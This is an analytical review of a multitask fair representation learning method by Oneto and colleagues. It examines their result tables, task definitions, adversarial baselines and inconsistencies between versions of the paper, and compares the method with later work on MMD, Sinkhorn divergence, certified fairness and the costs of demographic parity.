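The NeurIPS search covers 51 values of the weight penalty $\lambda$, 7 of the fairness weight $\gamma$ and 15 of the representation size $r$, or 5,355 combinations. Ten-fold cross-validation gives an error for each. Oneto and his coauthors shortlist the combinations with errors close to the best and choose the one with the lowest unfairness. The papers describe the shortlist as errors "above 90% of the smallest error", which every combination satisfies. They take the procedure from the team's earlier method, and Pontil's slides on that method define the shortlist as settings with at least 90% of the best *accuracy*. If the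 best error is 14%, this allows errors of up to 22.6%, so the rule can give up a good deal of accuracy for fairness. It also produces only one model per method. Reviewer 1 would have preferred to see the full trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

The NeurIPS paper compares the three variants with four other methods. One is the same network without a fairness term. Another, published by the team in 2018, constrains each task's outputs rather than the representation. The other two are the adversarial methods of Madras and colleagues (2018) and of Edwards and Storkey (2016), which train a representation so that a second model cannot predict gender from it.

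### Results with a linear network

These are the NeurIPS results on new tasks without gender as an input. Errors are in percent.

| Method | School error | School gap | University error | University gap | MovieLens error | MovieLens gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 13.8 | 0.088 | 15.6 | 0.075 | 18.2 | 0.128 |
| Constraint on outputs | 15.6 | 0.032 | 16.2 | 0.021 | 19.2 | 0.025 |
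| Madras and colleagues | 16.4 | 0.044 | 22.0 | 0.029 | 21.2 | 0.031 |
| Edwards and Storkey | 17.2 | 0.041 | 27.3 | 0.033 | 20.1 | 0.030 |
| Mean matching | 14.8 | 0.022 | 17.0 | 0.015 | 20.3 | 0.016 |
| MMD | 14.9 | 0.020 | 16.5 | 0.011 | 20.9 | 0.016 |
| Sinkhorn divergence | 14.8 | 0.017 | 16.0 | 0.009 | 18.9 | 0.011 |

Sinkhorn divergence has the best results. Compared with the network without a fairness term, it reduces the parity gap by 81% on School, 88% on University and 91% on MovieLens, and raises the error by 0.4 to 1.0 points. On all three datasets it has lower error and a smaller gap than the output constraint and the two adversarial methods. Mean matching and MMD also have smaller gaps than those methods, but they have higher error than the output constraint on University and MovieLens.

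Mean matching achieves most of the reduction in the gap. On School, it lowers the gap from 0.088 to 0.022, and Sinkhorn divergence lowers it by only another 0.005. Cases like the two-point example, where the means are equal but the acceptance rates are very different, do not seem to be a large problem in these data.

Fairness is worse on new tasks than on training tasks. With Sinkhorn divergence, the gap on School is 0.008 for schools in the training set and 0.017 for new ones. With the output constraint, it rises from 0.013 to 0.032, so the shared representation transfers better. On University, the gap with Sinkhorn divergence rises only from 0.008 to 0.009.

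The preprint also compares joint training with training a separate model for each task. On new School tasks, separate models have an error of 18.4% and a gap of 0.121 without a fairness constraint, and 19.4% and 0.055 with one. Joint training gives 13.8% and 0.088 without the constraint, and 14.8% and 0.022 with it. The difference in error is largest on MovieLens, where the constrained models have errors of 35.5% when trained separately and 20.3% when trained jointly. These lower errors support the case for sharing a representation even when fairness is not a concern. But a separate model never uses data from other tasks, so it is unclear what makes a task "new" for it, or why its error on School is 3 points higher on new tasks.

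### Results with a sigmoid network

With a sigmoid activation function, the three variants again beat the other fair methods on new School tasks, with smaller gaps and errors of 9.9% to 10.2%, compared with 12.9% to 13.5%. But fairness reduces accuracy more than it does in the linear network, because the sigmoid network without a fairness term has an error of only 7.7%.

On new University tasks without gender as an input, Edwards and Storkey's method beats all three variants on both measures, with an error of 11.0% and a gap of 0.101. Sinkhorn divergence, the best of the three, has 11.6% and 0.115. The NeurIPS paper doesn't mention this exception and concludes that all three variants perform better than state-of-the-art methods. In the IEEE version, Oneto and colleagues call it the only exception in the sigmoid experiments, but there are others. For example, on new University tasks with gender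 as an input, Madras and colleagues' method beats mean matching on both measures, with 10.3% and 0.191 against 10.8% and 0.200.

None of the methods makes the sigmoid network very fair on the University dataset. Sinkhorn divergence lowers the gap by about a third, from 0.175 to 0.115, and raises the error from 9.1% to 11.6%. When gender is an input, the network with the output constraint has a larger gap (0.241) than the network without a fairness term (0.212).

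### What counts as a task

In the published reviews of the NeurIPS paper by Oneto and colleagues, Reviewer 2 asked how many tasks each dataset had, how the authors had defined them and what the environment was. The authors replied by pointing to their description of how they leave out one task. The published paper describes each dataset's tasks in one sentence, and its supplement contains only mathematics.

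The description of the MovieLens experiment is hard to reconcile with the fairness measure. GroupLens, the University of Minnesota project that collected the ratings, recorded gender once for each user. If each user is a task, everyone in that task has the same gender, so there is no second group to compare and the parity gap is undefined. The comparison would make sense if each movie were a task and the people who rated it were the examples. That would require inputs describing users, but the only features described in the papers are those of movies.

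The School dataset has a similar problem, because neither the fairness penalty nor the parity gap can be computed for a single-sex school. Nuttall and colleagues report that nearly half of London's secondary schools were single-sex, and they used only mixed schools to estimate how the difference between girls and boys varied. Oneto and his coauthors don't say whether they removed the single-sex schools, skipped the penalty for them or did something else. Their description still counts 139 schools and lists whether a school is mixed or single-sex as an input.

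If the same students in the University dataset sat all ten exams, a representation that is fair for nine exams would be nearly as fair for the tenth. This would fit the small change from 0.008 to 0.009, but it would not show that fairness carries over to other students. Among the three datasets, the mixed London schools provide the clearest evidence that it does.

The average school has about 110 pupils, so a 30% test set has 33, or about 16 of each gender if the school is evenly mixed. If a perfectly fair model accepted half of each group, chance alone would produce an average measured gap of about 0.14. With ten equally common outputs, the average would be about 0.08. The reported gap for Sinkhorn divergence on new School tasks is 0.017, with a standard deviation of 0.001. Chance gaps would be smaller if most pupils got the same prediction or if the measurement pooled pupils from many schools,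 but the papers don't report the distribution of predictions or any pooling.

### The adversarial baselines

Reviewer 1 doubted that the comparison with the adversarial methods was fair. The reviewer wrote that such methods are usually designed for data that includes the sensitive attribute, and that they need a powerful adversary (the second model, trained to predict gender).

Oneto and his coauthors replied that the tables already included results with gender as an input. This answers the first point, and the reviewer accepted it. In the linear network, the adversarial methods do worse than Sinkhorn divergence in that setting too. On new School tasks, their errors are about 18%, with gaps of 0.042 and 0.056, compared with 13.1% and 0.018 for Sinkhorn divergence.

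The reply did not address the strength of the adversary. None of the three papers describes the adversary's size or training, or how its weight in the objective was chosen. For the linear experiments, the preprint explains that the adversarial methods use linear activations for a fair comparison, because the proposed method is also linear. That makes the prediction models similar, but if the adversary is linear too, it may miss differences between the groups that a stronger one would find. The results therefore show that the proposed method beats these implementations in most settings, but they are weaker evidence about adversarial training in general.

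### How far the tables can be checked

School and MovieLens are public, but the University data are private. Oneto and colleagues told the reviewers that they would release their code if the paper was accepted. Neither the published paper nor its page in the NeurIPS proceedings links to code, and the code link in Pontil's slides is for the 2018 method. Reviewer 2 considered the details insufficient to reproduce the results and asked for network sizes and optimisers. In the published paper, Oneto and colleagues give the range of sizes they searched, but not the sizes they chose or the optimiser settings. The meta-reviewer also wrote that a more thorough experimental evaluation would improve the paper.

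Some of the published figures disagree. For mean matching on the MovieLens training tasks, without gender as an input, the preprint reports a parity gap of 0.000 in one table and 0.007 in the next, though both tables list the same error of 17.27%. The IEEE version has 0.001 and 0.007, and the NeurIPS paper has 0.007.

The IEEE version also reports a parity gap of 1.019 for separate sigmoid models without a fairness constraint, on new University tasks with gender as an input. This value is impossible because the measure cannot exceed 1.

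The IEEE and NeurIPS results differ for the jointly trained sigmoid network without a fairness term, but agree up to rounding for mean matching. On new University tasks without gender as an input, the network's gap is 0.682 in the IEEE version and 0.175 in the NeurIPS paper. Mean matching has a gap of 0.136 in both, so it reduces unfairness by 80% in the IEEE version and by 22% in the NeurIPS paper. A gap of 0.682 is possible only if there are just two possible outputs. The NeurIPS paper's linear and sigmoid tables also have identical gaps and standard deviations for the network without a fairness term on new School and MovieLens tasks, although the errors differ widely.

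In the preprint's comparison of separate and joint training, the School errors of all four methods change by the same amounts between settings. Adding gender as an input lowers each error by 1.07 points, and moving to new tasks raises each by 3.06. The fairness constraint adds 1.07 points for both separate and joint models. All 16 School errors can be calculated exactly from four numbers, although their reported standard deviations range from 0.34 to 1.12. The University and MovieLens errors follow the same pattern to within 0.01, with different amounts, and so do the parity gaps on all three datasets. The MovieLens gaps fit the pattern with the value 0.000 but not with 0.007.

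The IEEE version repeats these errors, and the NeurIPS paper repeats those for joint training, rounded to one decimal place. In the NeurIPS paper's linear results, the errors of the other methods do not change by equal amounts. None of the three papers discusses the pattern or the conflicting figures, and the NeurIPS proceedings page lists no correction.

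## How the work compares with other research on fair representations

Other researchers had learned fair representations, used MMD to do so, and tested the results on new tasks before Oneto and his coauthors did. Richard Zemel and colleagues published a method in 2013 and briefly considered reusing its representations for other tasks. In 2016, Christos Louizos and colleagues introduced the variational fair autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs data, with an MMD penalty on differences between the groups. Edwards and Storkey published an adversarial method for demographic parity the same year.

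*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) applies the adversarial approach to a problem that Oneto's team also studied, in which a data owner shares a representation without knowing what others will predict from it. Besides the adversary, Madras and colleagues train a network to reconstruct the original inputs, which preserves information that a later task might need.

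Madras and colleagues proved that the best possible adversary's score is an upper limit on the parity gap of any yes-or-no classifier built on the representation. The score is the share of group 1 that the adversary identifies correctly, plus the share of group 2 that it identifies correctly, minus 1. Suppose a classifier accepts 50% of men and 30% of women. An adversary could copy it and guess "man" for everyone it accepts and "woman" for everyone else, which would correctly identify 50% of men and 70% of women. Its score would be 0.2, equal to the parity gap, and the best adversary scores at least as high. A weak adversary's score provides no such limit, and Madras and colleagues warn that relying on one would lead the data owner to underestimate unfairness. This supports Reviewer 1's concern about the adversaries in Oneto's experiments.

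Madras and colleagues tested transfer on the medical and insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (over or under 70) as the sensitive attribute. They froze the representation and trained ordinary classifiers on it to predict claims for ten medical conditions. They measured fairness by equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Of the five models they compared, theirs was the fairest on seven of the ten conditions.

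In that test the labels changed, but all the patients came from one dataset. In Oneto's setting the people change too, from one school to the next, and Theorem 1 bounds the average unfairness over all tasks from the same environment. The team also claimed to be the first to use multitask learning for fair representations. This is true relative to these four predecessors, because none of them trains on several prediction tasks at once.

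### Guarantees for every model on one representation

Other researchers bound the parity gap of every model that anyone could build on one particular representation, for one population, rather than an average over future tasks.

FARE, a method from 2023, gives each person one of a limited number of representations. The most unfair classifier is then the one that accepts exactly those representations that are more common in one group than in the other. Counting how many members of each group have each representation is enough to bound that classifier's parity gap, and therefore the gap of any other classifier that uses the representations.

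Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present a method called FRG in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. The user sets a maximum parity gap $\varepsilon$ and a probability $\delta$ of exceeding it.

1. Candidate selection trains a representation on one part of the data. It keeps as much information about the inputs as it can, subject to a constraint that the representation should pass the later test.
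2. An adversary learns to predict the sensitive attribute from the finished representation, using the same part of the data. For yes-or-no predictions, the parity gap equals the size of the covariance between prediction and attribute, divided by the attribute's variance. The adversary that best tracks the attribute in this sense is therefore also the most unfair model.
3. The fairness test applies the adversary to people whom neither of the first two steps used. It computes a confidence interval for the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. If the whole interval lies between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, FRG releases the representation. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It does not try again with another candidate, because repeated attempts would eventually pass by luck.

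The guarantee assumes that the adversary in the second step is the best possible. In practice the adversary is a trained network, and if a stronger one exists, some model could exceed $\varepsilon$ even though the representation passed. Luo and colleagues also tried bounds that need no adversary, but found them too loose to be useful.

They tested FRG on three datasets with $\delta=0.1$, training each method on 20 random training sets per setting. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned a representation in at least 90%. Twenty runs are few for checking a 10% violation rate, since even with no violations the true rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. FARE also stayed within the limits, but the bounds it certified were often several times larger than the intended $\varepsilon$. Several other methods, including that of Madras and colleagues, met the limit on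 validation data but then often exceeded it on test data. A low measured parity gap is therefore weaker evidence than a certificate, and Oneto reports only measured gaps in his experiments.

The owner of a new task could in principle run FRG's test on a representation from Oneto's method, but the test would require group labels and many more people than a school has. Suppose an average London school set aside all 110 of its pupils for the test, half of them girls, and the adversary could only guess at random. Even if the observed difference were zero, the confidence interval would extend to about 0.16. Certifying a limit of 0.04 would take about 850 pupils of each gender. The bound in Theorem 1, by contrast, improves with the number of schools and not with the number of pupils in each.

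FRG's guarantee holds however the labels change, but it may not hold if the population changes. Luo and colleagues leave shifts in the inputs or the sensitive attribute to future work. Tosca Lechner and colleagues showed in 2021 that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. This is because, if a representation distinguishes two people, there is a possible population in which everyone in group 1 resembles one of them and everyone in group 2 resembles the other. A model could then use the representation to separate the groups perfectly.

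This is consistent with Theorem 1, which bounds only an average over one environment. That environment can include an extreme population as long as it is rare.

An ordinary change in a group's base rate, its share of positive labels, can also undo parity. In *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained representations on data in which both groups had the same base rate, then tested them on data with fewer positive cases in one group. The parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19, although positive and negative cases each looked the same as before. Each group's distribution is a mixture of its positive and negative cases, so changing the proportions changes the distribution. This is another argument for training on many schools instead of a single population.

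### Later tests of MMD and Sinkhorn divergence

A representation can have a small MMD and still contain a good deal of information about the groups. Madras and colleagues measured the MMD of several of their representations with a Gaussian kernel of width 1. It was 0.011 for an ordinary network and 0.000034, about 300 times less, for a variant whose adversary received only the outputs. Yet a separate network predicted the patients' age group equally well from both representations, with 78.7% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

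Deka and Sutherland (2023), in *MMD-B-Fair*, address this by minimising the power of a statistical test instead of MMD itself. The test takes a sample from each group and decides whether the two distributions differ, and its power is the probability that it detects a real difference. Power depends on how large MMD is relative to its sampling noise. They base the calculation on a test that splits the data into $b$ blocks and averages the MMD² estimates, which makes the power approximately

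$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt b\,\frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V}}-t_\alpha\right).$$

Here $V$ is the variance of the estimate from one block, $t_\alpha$ is a threshold that sets the false alarm rate, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Training lowers this power for the sensitive attribute and raises it for the quantity to be predicted. It uses Gaussian kernels of many widths to detect differences at scales that a single kernel would miss. The NeurIPS paper does not mention a safeguard of this kind.

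On Adult, a US census dataset for predicting high incomes, networks trained to predict gender from these representations did no better than chance. But an MMD test with a learned kernel could still sometimes tell men and women apart using samples of 64 people. For the version trained for demographic parity, this happened at every strength of the fairness penalty. A classifier's failure to predict gender therefore doesn't prove that a representation is fair, which is also a weakness of adversarial methods.

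Deka and Sutherland also tested transfer, using five of the medical conditions from Madras and colleagues' experiment. On these new tasks, their method had demographic parity gaps between 0.13 and 0.34 when trained for demographic parity, but only between 0.04 and 0.18 when trained for equalized odds. The method of Madras and colleagues had a gap of 0.477 on all five tasks. Identical gaps on five tasks suggest that its representation had collapsed to little more than one yes-or-no feature, so it is not a strong baseline.

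*A Unified Framework for Comparing Distribution Matching Methods*, a manuscript by Ko, Gong and colleagues at Purdue University, compares the distances directly. The version marked as under review for the AISTATS 2026 conference tests MMD, Sinkhorn divergence and adversarial training in the same network architecture, on Adult and two other datasets. Each method matches the groups on either the representation or the outputs. Matching the outputs gave a better trade-off between accuracy and demographic parity.

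On the largest dataset, applying Sinkhorn divergence to the representation brought the parity gap down to 0.0025, but accuracy was almost 10% lower than with the other methods. The network had shrunk the representations, a shortcut that Oneto's penalty on large weights is meant to discourage. When Ko and colleagues rescaled the representations to have the same variance in every direction, the divergences of the different methods became similar. The NeurIPS paper reports no divergences after rescaling.

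Two other results favour matching the outputs over matching the representations. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), where the task is to label each pixel of an image, using MMD on the outputs was generally fairer than using it on the internal features. Using it on the internal features also made training unstable. Parikh and colleagues compared the two approaches on Dutch census data. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Matching the outputs gave 0.81 and matching the representations gave 0.71, with almost no parity gap in either case.

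These comparisons all evaluate fairness on the task used in training. Matching the outputs requires knowing the task and having group labels for it, and a shared representation is meant to remove both requirements for later tasks. When Madras and colleagues reused a network trained with a fairness constraint on its outputs, it was on average about as unfair on new tasks as a network trained without the constraint. In Oneto's linear experiments, too, the output constraint left larger gaps on new tasks than the shared representation did. Matching the outputs is better for a single known task, so matching representations makes sense mainly when later tasks are unknown.

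None of these later studies runs Oneto's multitask method itself. Deka and Sutherland cite it as a related use of MMD but leave it out of their comparison.

### The cost of demographic parity

Reviewer 2 objected to the goal, writing that demographic parity is rarely used alone. Oneto and his coauthors agreed that it is not the ultimate notion of fairness, and in their impact statement they leave the choice of definition to people.

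The main objection to parity is that it forces errors when the groups' base rates differ. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the base rates and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the model's error rates in the two groups. Within a group, the share of people the model accepts can differ from the base rate by at most the error rate, because each error adds or removes one acceptance. Under demographic parity the model accepts the same share $a$ of both groups, so

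$$|\pi_1-\pi_2|\;\le\;|\pi_1-a|+|a-\pi_2|\;\le\;e_1+e_2 .$$

If 50% of group 1 and 30% of group 2 have positive labels, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20% for any model that accepts both groups at the same rate. Accepting 50% of each group puts all of that error on group 2, while accepting 40% of each splits it evenly. No representation or training method can avoid this limit, but it matters less for a model that is already inaccurate. If the error is 14% in each group, the sum is already 28%, so the limit doesn't require any further loss of accuracy.

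Parikh and colleagues measured the drawbacks of enforcing equal distributions, using five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks. They used normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that allow a direct comparison of probability densities, so the results reflect the goal of equal distributions rather than the use of MMD or Sinkhorn divergence. On Adult, the parity gap fell from 0.40 to 0.04, but AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.79 and the gap in equalized odds rose from 0.28 to 0.40.

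They had made Adult harder for this test by removing half of the high-earning women, so that 6% of women and 31% of men were high earners. The increase in the equalized-odds gap also depends on the decision threshold. Parikh and colleagues chose thresholds that balance the two kinds of error. With the usual threshold of 0.5, the gap fell from 0.39 to 0.06, because the model predicted a high income for very few people of either gender. At the chosen thresholds, the gap rose on four of the seven tasks and fell on three, including both X-ray tasks, where parity lowered AUROC by only 0.01.

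They recommend matching the groups separately among people with positive labels and people with negative labels, which leads to equalized odds. Their main results for Adult show an AUROC of 0.86 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.08, but their table of individual runs lists gaps of 0.41 to 0.48 for the same method and dataset. Those gaps cannot average to 0.08, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The approach also depends on the labels of each task, while demographic parity does not, which is a strong practical reason to choose parity when later tasks are unknown.

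Parity is also closer to some legal standards than the reviewer's remark suggests. Luo and colleagues point to New York City's law on automated hiring tools and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 80% rule, which both compare groups' selection rates. An employer that hires 50% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants fails the 80% rule even if its decisions match the labels perfectly, because the women's rate is 60% of the men's.

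The moral case for parity is strongest when the labels are biased. Suppose that half of the men and half of the women are qualified for a job, but past managers recorded only 30% of the women as qualified. A model that reproduces these records makes no errors according to them and satisfies equalized odds, yet it continues the discrimination. A model that accepts half of each group has an error rate of at least 20% among women according to the records, though it could be right about all of them. The error in the inequality above then partly reflects how wrong the labels are.

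This argument requires a reason to believe that the true rates are equal, which the records alone cannot provide. In the authors' example of hospital beds, the rates could differ because one group may be sicker, and parity would then deny beds to patients who need them. Even when the rates are equal, parity determines only how many women the model accepts. If the managers were especially unfair to mothers, a model trained on their records could achieve parity by accepting more women without children.
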